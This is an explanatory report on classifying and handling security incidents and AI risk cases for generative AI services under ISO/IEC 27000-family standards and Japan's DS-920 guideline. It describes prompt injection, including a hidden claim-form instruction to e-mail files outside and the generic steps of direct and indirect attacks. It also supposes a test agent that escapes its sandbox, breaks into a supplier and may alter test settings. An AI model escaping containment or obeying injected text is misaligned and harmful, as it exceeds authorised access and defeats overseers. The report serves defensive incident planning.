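# Information security incident handling for generative AI services under JIS Q 27000 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family

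## What counts as an information security incident, and what makes up a generative AI service

Information security incident handling means detecting, reporting and assessing events that threaten an organisation's information, responding to them, and learning from them. The best-known standards for it belong to the ISO/IEC 27000 family, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. Japan adopts the main ones as national standards labelled JIS Q (JIS stands for Japanese Industrial Standards). Their committees settled the central definitions before generative AI services, which produce text, code or images on request, came into wide use. DS-920, the Japanese government's binding guideline for ministries on procuring and using generative AI, still uses the definition of a security incident in JIS Q 27000:2019,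 but adds a second category for harmful AI behaviour that the definition does not cover.

### The standards and their Japanese editions

An information security management system (ISMS) is the set of policies, roles, processes and controls by which an organisation manages risks to its information. According to the introduction to *情報セキュリティ，サイバーセキュリティ及びプライバシー保護－情報セキュリティマネジメントシステム－要求事項* (2023), the Japanese Standards Association (JSA)'s Japanese text of ISO/IEC 27001, an ISMS is meant to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and to give interested parties confidence that the organisation manages its risks adequately. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access the information, integrity means that it is accurate and complete, and availability means that it is there when someone needs it.

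Four standards matter for incident handling:

- **ISO/IEC 27000** gives an overview of the family. Until July 2026 it was also the family's dictionary.
- **ISO/IEC 27001** sets the requirements for an ISMS. Certification bodies audit against this one.
- **ISO/IEC 27002** is a catalogue of controls, meaning measures such as malware protection, backups and access restrictions, with guidance on putting each into practice. An annex to ISO/IEC 27001 lists the same controls.
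- **ISO/IEC 27035** is a series that expands on the incident controls in ISO/IEC 27002. Part 1 holds the principles and the process.

An organisation can pass or fail an audit against ISO/IEC 27001, whereas ISO/IEC 27002 and 27035 are guidance. JSA's *情報セキュリティ，サイバーセキュリティ及びプライバシー保護－情報セキュリティ管理策* (2024), the Japanese text of ISO/IEC 27002, allows an organisation to add its own controls where its risk assessment shows a need for them. These can include AI-specific measures, such as those in the newer ISO/IEC 27090:2026.

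A Japanese edition has the same number as the international standard but its own year. The dates below come from *ISO/IEC 27000 ファミリー規格について* (2025), a guide to the family by JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that follows the committee's work.

| International edition | Japanese edition | Contents of the Japanese edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27000:2018 (February 2018) | JIS Q 27000:2019 (March 2019) | Terms and definitions only |
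| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 (October 2022) | JIS Q 27001:2023 (September 2023) | Full text |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022/Amd 1:2024 (February 2024) | JIS Q 27001:2025 | Only the amendment, which concerns climate change |
| ISO/IEC 27002:2022 (February 2022) | JIS Q 27002:2024 (June 2024) | Full text |

JIS Q 27001:2025, in the third row, contains only the changes to the 2023 text, so a reader needs both documents. Readers can mistake it for a new edition of the requirements.

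### Events and incidents

JIS Q 27000:2019 distinguishes an information security event from an information security incident. An event is an identified occurrence in a system, service or network that indicates a possible breach of security policy, a failed control, or a previously unknown situation that may matter for security. An incident is one or more unwanted or unexpected events that are likely to harm operations and threaten information security. The English definition of an incident is older than the Japanese edition. The IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces it under *Information Security Incident* from the 2014 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, where the threshold is "a significant probability".

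The definition of an incident breaks down into four tests, and an occurrence has to pass all of them:

1. There is at least one information security event. Several small events can count together as one incident.
2. The event was unwanted or unexpected. Either is enough. A planned penetration test, in which hired testers attack the system, may set off the same alarms as a real attack, but the organisation both wanted and expected it.
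3. It has a significant probability of compromising business operations.
4. It threatens information security, that is, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information.

A significant probability of harm is enough, so no one has to prove that harm occurred. The definition does not quantify "significant", so each organisation has to set its own threshold, preferably before it needs one. If an AI service gives a user dangerous medical advice but no information has leaked, changed or become unavailable, the event may well fail the fourth test. DS-920's second category exists to cover such cases.

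For example, an employee leaves a laptop on a train and phones the help desk. The reported loss is already an information security event, because a device outside the company's control indicates a possible breach. Whether it is also an incident depends on what the help desk finds out next. Suppose the laptop was switched off, its disk was strongly encrypted, its files were backed up, and the employee has a spare machine by noon. The loss is unwanted but unlikely to compromise operations or expose anything, so it remains only an event. If the disk was instead unencrypted and held the customer list, a stranger could read the list, and the company might have to halt sales work to deal with the consequences. The loss is then an incident from the moment the help desk learns what was on the disk, even if nobody ever opens the laptop.

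The current incident standard draws the lines elsewhere. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Information security incident management — Part 1* (2023), the document known as ISO/IEC 27035-1:2023, has its own definitions of both terms:

| | JIS Q 27000:2019 | ISO/IEC 27035-1:2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Possible policy breach, failed control, or unknown situation that may matter for security | Possible breach of information security, or failed control |
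| Incident: character of the events | Unwanted or unexpected | Related and identified |
| Incident: likelihood | Significant probability | Events that "can" do harm |
| Incident: harm | To operations *and* to information security | To the organisation's assets *or* to its operations |

Read literally, ISO/IEC 27035-1 defines an event more narrowly than the Japanese standard does, and an incident more widely. The encrypted laptop is itself a company asset, so its loss could count as an incident under ISO/IEC 27035-1 while remaining an event under the Japanese standard. The text around the definitions makes this difference less sharp. It says that an event need not have any implications for confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that organisations therefore do not classify every event as an incident. But it also lists the theft of assets that contain information among possible incidents,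 so the classification of the encrypted laptop remains unclear.

For a generative AI service, the difference in how the standards define an event may matter more. Staff will often see the service behave oddly in a way that matches no known breach or failed control. The Japanese definition covers this as a "previously unknown situation", but the wording of the newer international definition does not.

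The choice of definition matters because, under ISO/IEC 27035-1, an organisation should resolve an incident within a defined time frame, whereas delay is less important for an event. A company that uses one definition in its procedures and the other in its contracts will eventually have a deadline that has started under one document but not the other. It should choose one definition and cite it with its year.

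### The 2026 change to the vocabulary

The year matters because a sixth edition replaced ISO/IEC 27000:2018, the international parent of JIS Q 27000:2019, in July 2026. The last change listed in the foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security management systems — Overview* (2026) is that "it is no longer a terminology document". The new edition defines only the terms it needs to explain concepts and principles. IsecT's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026), a note by a consultancy that follows these standards, reports that 65 definitions were removed and 12 remain, and that the document shrank from 34 pages to 11.

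In 2023, the committee planned to delete the definitions from ISO/IEC 27000 and put those shared across the family into a new annex, though the contents list of the published edition shows no annex. According to JIPDEC, the committee wanted the change because updating the definitions had become difficult. ISO/IEC 27000 was meant to be a plain glossary of definitions that the experts on each standard had already debated, but some participants came to believe that the debate belonged in the revision of ISO/IEC 27000 itself.

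The same contents list describes 18 standards related to an ISMS. ISO/IEC 27035, the incident standard, is not among them, so readers who use the new overview to find standards in the family will not find it there.

How the change in vocabulary affects a text depends on whether the text cites a dated edition and whether it defines the terms itself. Under the usual ISO/IEC rule, a reference with a year points to that edition only, and a reference without a year points to the latest one. DS-920 cites JIS Q 27000:2019, so its definition of an incident has not changed. ISO/IEC 27035-1 refers to ISO/IEC 27000 without a year for its general terms, and that reference now points to an edition with a dozen definitions. This has little effect, because ISO/IEC 27035-1 defines "event" and "incident" itself. A contract or internal policy that refers to "an incident as defined in ISO/IEC 27000", with no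 year and no definition of its own, needs correcting.

There is no sign yet of a Japanese revision. JSA (2026) lists the standards being revised by the association that drafted the first JIS Q 27000. None of the six Q-series entries in the list for 16 June 2026 is JIS Q 27000. This is weak evidence, since the list covers only the association's own programme and predates the new international edition by some weeks. The three Japanese editions of 2019, 2023 and 2024 followed their international counterparts after 13, 11 and 28 months. At that pace, a Japanese counterpart to the July 2026 edition would appear between the middle of 2027 and the end of 2028.

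It is unclear what such a revision would contain. JSA's *情報技術－セキュリティ技術－情報セキュリティマネジメントシステム－用語* (2014) records that when Japan first adopted the standard, the drafters kept the definitions and cut the overview. The 2026 edition keeps the overview and cuts the definitions. A faithful translation would therefore drop most of the current JIS Q 27000, and the drafters may prefer to leave the 2019 text unchanged or withdraw it. Until they decide, DS-920 and similar texts rely on a definition that is still usable but not backed by an international document.

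### The five phases of incident handling

ISO/IEC 27035-1 organises the work into five phases. The incident controls in ISO/IEC 27002 match them closely, as the control titles show:

| Phase | What people do | Controls in ISO/IEC 27002:2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and prepare | Write a policy and plan, form and train a team | 5.24 Incident management planning and preparation |
| Detect and report | Notice events and pass them on | 6.8 Information security event reporting |
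| Assess and decide | Judge whether an event is an incident | 5.25 Assessment and decision on information security events |
| Respond | Contain the incident, investigate it, restore normal operation | 5.26 Response to information security incidents; 5.28 Collection of evidence |
| Learn lessons | Change controls and procedures | 5.27 Learning from information security incidents |

Control 6.8 has a different first digit because it is one of the people controls. It covers staff who notice something and report it. Technical detection is covered mainly by 8.15 (logging) and 8.16 (monitoring activities). An AI service needs both staff reporting and technical detection, since the first person to notice a problem may be a user reading a strange answer.

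The definitions are applied in the third phase, when somebody has to take the help desk's note about the laptop, run through the tests and write down a decision. The same person faces a second choice, described in IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27035-1*, between patching things up to get back to business quickly and collecting forensic evidence even if that delays the repair. Evidence collection is part of the response, but a team cannot collect evidence from a machine it has already wiped.

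ISO/IEC 27035-1 also defines roles for handling incidents. A point of contact receives reports. An incident management team leads the work across all five phases and deals with outside parties. One or more incident response teams do the technical work under an incident coordinator. If an incident becomes more than these teams can handle, responsibility should pass quickly to the organisation's crisis management and return to them once the crisis is over. Following the guidance in full can take significant resources, so the standard recommends that an organisation scale it to its size and risks. In a small firm, two people may cover all of these roles.

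The last phase requires actual changes, not just a list of what went wrong. IsecT would extend it to near misses, which are events that did little or no harm but could have done more. The encrypted laptop is an example. The company lost a machine, but it also learned that the encryption worked and that staff leave laptops on trains.

IsecT also criticises the standard because its language is almost entirely about IT. The standard offers little help to an organisation facing fraud or piracy, where the computers are incidental. Harmful AI output raises a similar difficulty, because the computers may be working as their builders intended.

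### The parts of a generative AI service

A generative AI service has several parts, often controlled by different organisations, and an incident can begin in any of them.

Suppose that a claims handler at an insurance company asks an AI assistant whether a customer's policy covers flood damage. The service handles the question in roughly these steps:

1. The provider's software puts together one long text. It starts with the system prompt, which holds standing instructions such as "answer only questions about insurance". Notes from earlier conversations may follow.
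2. The software searches the insurer's files for relevant passages, here the customer's policy, and adds them. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
3. It adds the claims handler's question and sends the whole text to the model, which generates a reply piece by piece.
4. The reply may contain a request to use a tool, for instance to look up a claim in a database or send an e-mail. Software outside the model carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. A system that pursues a goal through repeated actions of this kind is an AI agent.
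5. The software shows the final answer to the claims handler and writes a record to the logs.

Three roles share control of these parts. The developer builds the model, the provider offers a service built on it, and the user, a person or an organisation, uses that service. Here the insurer and its claims handler are the user. One company can hold more than one role. An insurer that builds its own assistant on another company's model is both provider and user, and an AI company that sells a chatbot built on its own model is both developer and provider.

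| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that turns input text into output | Developer; the provider chooses the version |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before every conversation | Provider; a business user can often add its own |
| Retrieved documents | Files that the service searches for each question | User organisation owns the files; provider runs the search |
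| Tools | Other software that the service can operate | Provider connects them; user organisation grants access to its accounts |
| Memory | Notes that the service keeps from one conversation to the next | Provider stores them; the user can often view or delete them |
| Logs | Records of inputs, outputs and tool use | Each party keeps its own |

These are the usual arrangements, but there are many exceptions. The most common involves models that developers let anyone download. A provider that runs a copy of such a model on its own machines can stop or replace it without asking the developer, but it did not train the model and may know little about the training data.

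The parts also hold different information. What the claims handler types does not change the model unless the developer later uses the conversation for training. Confidential information from daily work collects in the retrieved documents, the memory and the logs. A full log of every conversation is a second copy of everything confidential that anyone has typed or the service has retrieved, and it is easy to overlook because often fewer people know that it exists.

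All three properties in the fourth test apply here. Confidentiality fails if the assistant shows one customer's policy to another. Integrity fails if someone alters a document in the insurer's files, and the assistant will then repeat the false version as fluently as the true one. Availability fails if an outage at the developer takes the assistant offline, which can happen even when the insurer has no contract with the developer.

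Such cases make the third phase of incident handling harder than it was for the laptop. The insurer could find out by itself what was on the disk and whether encryption protected it. To find out why the assistant produced a customer's address in the wrong conversation, it may need the provider's record of which documents the search returned, and perhaps the developer's record of what the model received. ISO/IEC 27035-1 notes that many incidents cross organisational boundaries and that no single organisation can easily resolve them. With a generative AI service, the user may not even be able to tell an event from an incident without help from the provider and the developer.

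## Deciding which procedure applies to an event

Whoever receives a report of a problem with a generative AI service usually has to pass it on before anyone knows the cause. Japanese ministries have two main routes. The security team handles information security incidents, and the ministry's chief AI officer leads the response to what DS-920 calls risk cases specific to generative AI. DS-920 binds only ministries, so a private company can organise this as it likes, but it still needs to decide who responds when its AI service causes harm that the security procedure didn't anticipate.

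### The two categories in DS-920

The current text of DS-920 is デジタル社会推進会議幹事会's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), which the executive committee of the government's digital council adopted on 12 June 2026. For security incidents it points to JIS Q 27000:2019 and adds nothing. For risk cases it has a definition of its own, with three parts:

- The risk is specific to generative AI systems.
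- The risk has materialised, or someone has noticed signs that it may.
- The effects could be serious.

DS-920 does not explain "specific" or "serious", so a ministry has to work out their meaning from the examples. A strict reading of "specific" would exclude most of the risks, since a human clerk can also give a false answer or write something prejudiced. The second part is broad enough that signs alone qualify, so a near miss can be a risk case.

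The two categories can overlap, because one is defined by what is under threat (information and operations) and the other by where the risk comes from. Asking whether there was an attacker does not separate them, because the JIS definition does not mention attackers. An unencrypted laptop left on a train, for example, is a security incident even without an attack.

### What section 6.7 requires

The rules on risk cases are in section 6.7 of DS-920. It starts from the premise that precautions cannot reduce risk to zero, so ministries have to prepare a response as well. It then gives seven examples:

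1. The AI produced output containing prejudice or discrimination, for instance about race, sex or culture, that could become a major social problem.
2. The AI generated offensive or dangerous content.
3. The AI gave false information, and a user who relied on it suffered a disadvantage or caused one to a third party.
4. A user unintentionally generated and used content resembling an existing work, with a high likelihood of a copyright problem, and the rights holder asked for its removal.
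5. A voice-response function sounded like a famous person, who asked the ministry to stop using it.
6. Staff published an AI-generated image without noticing that it looked unnatural, and the public criticised it.
7. Speech recognition misheard what someone said, and somebody pointed out that an important record made from it was therefore inaccurate.

None of the seven items on the list is an attack. The definition requires only signs, so it would be a mistake for an official to wait for a complaint before reporting. An official who used the list as a checklist might do so, because in the last five items, in addition to the faulty output, a person has already suffered a disadvantage, complained, or found the error.

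Each ministry's chief AI officer (CAIO), a senior official who oversees its use of generative AI, has to prepare the procedure in advance. When a risk case occurs, the CAIO and the "provider" (the official who runs the system for the ministry) lead a response proportionate to the case's importance and effects. DS-920 does not directly apply to a company that supplies the system, so the ministry has to secure the company's cooperation through their contract.

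The CAIO reports each risk case to the secretariat of the government's advisory board on advanced AI use when the case occurs and again after the response. Experts from inside and outside government sit on the board. The Digital Agency runs the secretariat, which collects what ministries have learned and can advise the reporting ministry during the response. Section 6.7 sets no deadline in hours or days for either report.

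The threshold for ordinary staff is less clear. The main text of DS-920 requires each CAIO to write rules under which users report risk cases. The template for those rules, in an annex, calls for prompt reporting of only the "particularly serious" ones. Since a risk case must already be capable of serious effects, a ministry that copies the template sets a second, higher threshold for staff, who are the most likely to notice a problem first. The CAIO cannot report a case to the board if staff decide not to report it. A ministry can avoid this by deleting the qualifier.

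DS-920 gives the example of a mixed case in which a cyberattacker contaminates a system's training data, making the model less accurate and more likely to produce biased output. The ministry should generally follow its existing procedure for security incidents, while the two teams coordinate or work on the case together. If personal information has leaked, the ministry also follows its procedure for such leaks, and the staff responsible for data protection join the two teams.

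### What the June 2026 revision changed

The first edition, デジタル社会推進会議幹事会's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2025), already had the two categories and the rule on mixed cases. The revision applied section 6.7 to a wider range of AI systems and added corresponding examples.

| | First edition, May 2025 | Revision, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI subject to the full requirements | Systems that generate text | Text or voice as input; text, images or voice as output |
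| AI agents | Outside the scope, for later consideration | Subject to the governance rules and section 6.7, but with few specific measures |
| Examples of risk cases | Four (numbers 1 to 4 above) | Seven |

The three new examples follow from the wider scope, since all of them concern voice or images. The board's secretariat (先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード事務局) had explained the plan in March in *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案* (2026). One slide sorts the risk cases by the stage at which they arise: entering a prompt, generating content, checking the output, and publishing it. Its first row describes someone leaking confidential or personal information by mistakenly entering it in an environment connected to the outside. The seven examples in the final text don't include this case, which makes it harder to classify one of the most common mistakes staff make with chatbots.

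The revision took effect in stages. CAIOs had until 30 June 2026 to put their own measures in place. The wider governance scope, which includes agents, applied from 1 July, and the rest from 1 September.

Ministries have therefore had to report serious failures of AI agents since July, although none of the seven examples involves an agent. Section 6.7 also describes risk cases as arising from a system's outputs, while an agent may do damage through an action, such as deleting a file. The sensible reading is that the section covers such actions, since they carry out requests in the model's output. Otherwise, bringing agents under the section would achieve very little. An agent example in the next revision would still help.

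### Two other definitions of an AI incident

Organisations outside the Japanese government are more likely to come across the term "AI incident". At least two definitions are relevant, and neither matches DS-920's risk case.

Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute published a framework called AI-IRS (AI Incident Response System) in January 2026. The institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's behaviour unexpectedly departs from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk tolerance of society or an organisation. An ordinary incident has a separate definition, taken from a 2014 US federal law, which covers threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority", as well as breaches of law, security policy or acceptable-use rules.

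The other definition is international. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) contains draft definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. According to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI site, experts and policymakers discussed them for more than 18 months. An AI incident, in the wording that the website beSpacific reproduces, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

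- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm. If the harm is only potential, the term is "AI hazard".

| | DS-920: risk case | AI-IRS: AI incident | OECD: AI incident |
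|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A risk specific to generative AI materialises or shows signs of doing so | An AI system departs from ethical norms or safety standards | Developing or using an AI system, or its malfunction, leads to harm |
| Must it be unexpected? | No | Yes | No |
| Must harm have occurred? | No | No | Yes |
| Threshold | Effects could be serious | Risk tolerance of society or the organisation | One of the listed harms |

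The same event can fall into different categories under DS-920, AI-IRS and the OECD's definitions. Suppose a health ministry's chatbot drafts a reply recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, and an official stops it before the user sees it. Under DS-920 this is a risk case, because it is a sign of a risk with potentially serious effects. Under AI-IRS it is probably an AI incident. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard, because nobody was harmed.

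Suppose a fraudster uses a voice generator to imitate a company director and persuades an accountant to transfer money. The software worked as designed, so under AI-IRS it is hard to find any departure in the system's behaviour. The OECD's definition clearly covers the event, because the use of an AI system led to a loss of property. DS-920 would cover it only if the voice generator belonged to a ministry, and even then its examples are mostly about accidents rather than deliberate misuse.

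The definitions also disagree about known faults. If a provider tells its customers before launch that its model ranks job applicants from some regions lower than others, and the model then does so, the behaviour departs from ethical norms but is hardly unexpected. Read literally, the AI-IRS definition excludes it, whereas the DS-920 and OECD definitions do not require behaviour to be unexpected. An organisation that adopts AI-IRS should interpret "unexpected" loosely, so that a provider cannot keep a fault from counting as an AI incident by predicting it.

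The OECD definition is useful for counting harms across countries, but it is a poor guide to whether to start responding, because a response is most valuable before the harm occurs. The DS-920 and AI-IRS definitions suit this decision better. A company that publishes a count of "AI incidents" should state which definition it used, since the total could differ greatly from one definition to another.

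### Eight cases

The table below applies the definitions to eight cases at an insurance company with an AI assistant, assuming the insurer has adopted DS-920's two categories. All eight events are unwanted or unexpected, so the table has no column for that test. The last column gives the procedure to start with, which may change once the cause is clear.

| Case | Security event? | Likely harm to operations? | Threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability? | Risk case under DS-920? | Start with |
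|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false answer costs a customer money | Doubtful | Rarely | Disputed | Yes | Risk case |
| The assistant produces a biased output | Only if the cause is unclear | Possible | No, unless someone altered data | Yes | Risk case, with a check for tampering |
| Someone poisons the training set | Yes | Likely if the model is in use | Yes: integrity | Yes, if the outputs could do serious harm | Security, both teams |
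| A document contains an injected instruction | Yes | Depends on what the assistant did | Depends on what the assistant did | Disputed | Security |
| One customer sees another's data | Yes | Disputed if the leak is small | Yes: confidentiality | Possible | Security and data protection |
| An employee pastes secrets into a public chatbot | Yes | Depends on the secrets | Yes: confidentiality | Disputed | Security |
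| The model is unavailable | Yes | Depends on the alternatives | Usually: availability | No | Security |
| An agent breaks into another system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Security, both teams |

**The false answer.** The assistant tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage. She pays for repairs, and the insurer then rejects the claim. This closely matches DS-920's third example. It is probably not even a security event, because there is no sign of a security policy breach or failed control, and invented answers are not really a previously unknown situation. Whether it threatens integrity is a harder question, discussed below.

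The assistant's biased output advises staff to look more closely at claims from people with foreign names. No information has leaked, changed or disappeared, so the security definition does not apply, but the insurer can know this only if it knows what caused the bias. The cause could be ordinary training data, a badly written system prompt, or data that an attacker altered.

**The poisoned training set** is DS-920's own example of a mixed case, so the security procedure comes first. The dispute is about whose incident it is. If the attacker altered the developer's training data, the insurer's information is intact, though its operations may suffer. The JIS definition does not specify whose information must be under threat, so the insurer can treat the case as its own incident. It will need to do so if it wants its security team to question the developer.

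A mistake can have a similar effect. The AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical company whose supplier has further trained a model on mislabelled data. The model's false instructions then damage the company's relationship with a business partner. The stored data is inaccurate, so its integrity is in question even though there was no attack.

**The injected instruction.** A customer's claim form contains hidden text telling the assistant to e-mail the file to an outside address. The attempt alone is a security event. It becomes an incident if the assistant sent the file, or probably would have sent it if nobody had intervened. Prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, is highly specific to generative AI, so it fits the definition of a risk case but not the examples, none of which involves an attack. The AI Safety Institute includes a very similar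 scenario among its AI incidents, in which an agent reads a report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods that nobody ordered. The classification matters little for the insurer, because even a mixed case starts with the security procedure.

**One customer's data shown to another.** If the assistant shows one customer's address to another customer, everyone would call it a security incident. The Japanese definition is harder to apply because it also requires likely harm to operations, and the insurer's work carries on as before. The wider definition in ISO/IEC 27035-1 covers the event more easily. An organisation that uses the Japanese definition can still treat the event as an incident by counting investigations, complaints and legal duties as effects on its operations. It should write this into its procedure so that the person on duty does not have to settle the question.

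An employee pastes an unpublished merger plan into a free chatbot to improve the wording. If company rules forbid this, it is already a security event. Whether it is also an incident depends on how likely it is to cause harm, which depends on whether the chatbot's provider keeps the text, trains on it or lets its staff read it.

The definitions differ on whether this event is an AI matter. Under AI-IRS, it is not an AI incident, because the chatbot behaved normally, but it is an ordinary incident, because the employee broke the acceptable-use rules. The secretariat's March proposal included it among the risk cases, but the final text of DS-920 does not. This may be because section 6.7 is about outputs and this problem lies in the input, although the seventh example, the misheard recording, also starts with an input. A ministry can reasonably handle a single mistake as a security matter and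 tell the CAIO if the same thing keeps happening, because the remedy may then be a better approved tool.

An outage in which the developer's model stops responding for a day is not a risk specific to generative AI, because any online service can fail this way. Classifying it as a security event is also questionable. Availability is a property of information, and if the claims handlers can still open every policy by hand, they have lost a convenience rather than access to information. Starting with the security procedure is still sensible, because an attack that overloads the service looks the same from outside.

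Suppose the insurer tests an AI agent's hacking skills in an environment the insurer believes is isolated. The agent gets out and breaks into a software supplier's systems, although nobody told it to.

The supplier's classification is simple because someone or something gained access without permission, and the JIS definition applies whether or not it was a person. The insurer's is more complicated. The insurer wanted and expected attacks, as in a penetration test, but that excuses only the attacks within the test, and nobody wanted the agent to break into another company's systems.

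The agent may also affect the information of the insurer running it. On its way out, it might change the test settings, which would be a loss of integrity, or read files it had no permission to open, which would be a loss of confidentiality.

The case also closely fits the AI-IRS definition, since the agent departed from safety standards in a way that hardly anyone would tolerate. If a ministry's agent did the same, it would probably be a mixed case under DS-920. But the guideline's only example of a mixed case involves a human cyberattacker damaging an AI system, whereas here the AI system is the attacker. The ministry's security team would have to contain its own agent while helping the victim, and would need people who understand why the agent acted as it did.

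### Whether a fabricated answer is a loss of integrity

The first case in the table depends on what integrity means. If it means that information is accurate and complete, an invented answer about flood cover seems to lack integrity, because it is wrong information. That definition does not require anyone to have altered a correct original. On this reading, every serious fabrication would be a candidate for the security procedure.

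The opposing argument is that security protects information the organisation already has. The customer's policy is still in the insurer's files and still correct, and the assistant produced a new, false statement. If that counted as a loss of integrity, so would every wrong statement an employee makes on the telephone, and the security team would have to handle ordinary customer complaints.

The wording of the Japanese documents mostly supports the narrower view. DS-920 lists false information among the risk cases, but this alone is not decisive because the categories can overlap. Its procurement checklist names accuracy and integrity as separate qualities of data. DS-920 also quotes a description of AI security from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which covers leaks through unauthorised manipulation and unintended changes to or stoppages of AI systems, but doesn't mention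 false answers. Under the US definition that AI-IRS uses, a threat to integrity must occur "without lawful authority", and the insurer has authorised its assistant to answer customers' questions.

The narrower view is better as a general rule, but DS-920's seventh example shows its limit. When speech recognition software mistranscribes a meeting and staff save the result as the official record, the organisation holds an inaccurate record that others will rely on. It makes little difference to those readers whether an intruder changed the record or the software introduced the error. DS-920 treats this as a risk case, and it is also a plausible loss of integrity.

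A workable threshold is therefore the point at which a false output enters a record that people or software rely on. If the assistant only displays the wrong answer about flood cover, the insurer has a risk case. If the assistant writes "flood damage covered" into the claims database, the insurer should also open a security incident, because it has to find and correct the entry and anything that later depended on it. Agents make such false entries more common, since they can write to databases without anyone reading the text first. No standard sets this threshold, so an organisation that adopts it has to state it in its own procedure.

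### One procedure or two

Separate procedures have advantages. A security specialist knows how to trace an intruder and preserve a disk, but may not know whether a chatbot's remark about an ethnic group is unlawful or merely clumsy. A second procedure also covers harm that the security definition leaves out, such as the biased advice about foreign names, which might otherwise be nobody's responsibility. Because every CAIO reports to the same board, ministries can also learn from each other's mistakes even when no security rule requires a report.

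The main drawback is that the person who chooses the procedure often lacks the facts needed to decide. The AI Safety Institute notes that organisations often detect an AI incident as a cybersecurity incident first, and trace it to the AI only when they analyse the cause. The reverse can also happen. Staff may report a biased answer to the CAIO, whose team adjusts the system prompt and closes the case. If poisoned data caused the bias, the attacker still has access, and the change may have destroyed evidence. DS-920's rule on mixed cases would prevent this, but only if somebody recognises that the case is mixed.

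Two teams can also each assume that the other is handling a problem, or spend the first hours discussing whose it is. A small company may not have two teams. Unlike DS-920, AI-IRS adds AI-specific abilities to the existing incident response. DS-920 does partly combine the two categories for suppliers, because a single item in its contract checklist covers the supplier's duties for both.

There is little public evidence on which arrangement works better. The argument about missing facts seems the strongest, though, and it applies mainly to the beginning of a case. Specialist judgement becomes useful a little later, once there is something to judge. That favours one place for reports and one initial procedure, with separate specialists who join as needed. The person on duty could work through these questions:

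1. Could someone have disclosed, altered or blocked access to information, or is the cause still unknown? If so, start the security procedure and preserve the evidence before changing the system.
2. Could the output or action have serious effects on people, whatever the answer to the first question? If so, bring in the CAIO or whoever is responsible for AI.
3. Does the case involve personal information? If so, bring in the data protection staff as well.
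4. Has the investigation found the cause? If so, revise the classification and record the reason.

The first question is only for outputs that are unusual for the service, repeat in a pattern, or appear soon after a change to the data, the model or the tools. Strictly speaking, the cause of an individual wrong answer is nearly always unknown, and a busy service may produce thousands of them, so routine errors can go to the people responsible for quality.

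## How prompt injection and leakage through outputs work

The hidden instruction in the customer's claim form can work without anyone breaking into a system. The assistant had permission to read the customer's file and send e-mail, and the claims handler who opened the form had permission to use the assistant. The instruction can work because of how a language model handles text.

### Why a language model has no boundary between instructions and data

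Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to a database. Suppose an insurer's website asks for a policy number, and the program inserts whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a number can change the command, and the database may then return or delete every policy in it.

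Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the gap. The database treats the value only as data, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

A language model has no such gap. Software splits the one long text that the service puts together into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates how probable each possible next token is, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the calculation starts again. In symbols, the model computes

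P(next token | all earlier tokens).

The insurer's instructions and the stranger's claim form are both among the "earlier tokens". The formula does not distinguish text that the model should obey from text that it should only read.

Developers try to separate instructions from data by training models to give the system prompt priority, marking outside text as data, and filtering for injected instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that all these methods impose this distinction on a technology that does not contain it. The marks around a document are also just tokens. Training makes the model likely to follow them, whereas a parameterised SQL query works for every possible input.

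David C prefers the comparison with a "confused deputy", a program that has more rights than the person making a request and wrongly uses those rights on that person's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because the risk remains whatever the programmer does.

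### Direct and indirect injection

*AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), an AI security guideline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker types the manipulated text into the service, while in indirect injection the model reads it in other material.

Direct injection is the simpler of the two:

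1. The attacker opens a conversation, often with an ordinary account.
2. The attacker enters text that competes with the system prompt. It may tell the model to drop its earlier instructions, ask it to play a role, put the request in an unusual format, or disguise it as a harmless task such as a grammar exercise.
3. If the model follows the text, the reply contains something the provider meant to prevent.
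4. If not, the attacker rewrites the text and tries again.

Prompt injection is often called jailbreaking, although strictly that term covers only injection that makes a model disregard its safety rules. The attacker gains little access beyond what the service already has, but that access may be extensive. The ministry's examples include extracting documents from the store the service searches, and getting the model to write commands that alter or delete records in a connected database.

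In indirect injection, the attacker needs no account and never sees the conversation:

1. The attacker puts an instruction in something the service is likely to read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a claim form. A human reader may not notice it.
2. Later, perhaps weeks later, a legitimate user asks an ordinary question.
3. The service retrieves the attacker's text and adds it to the text that the model receives.
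4. The model follows the instruction. It may write a false answer, or a request to use a tool.
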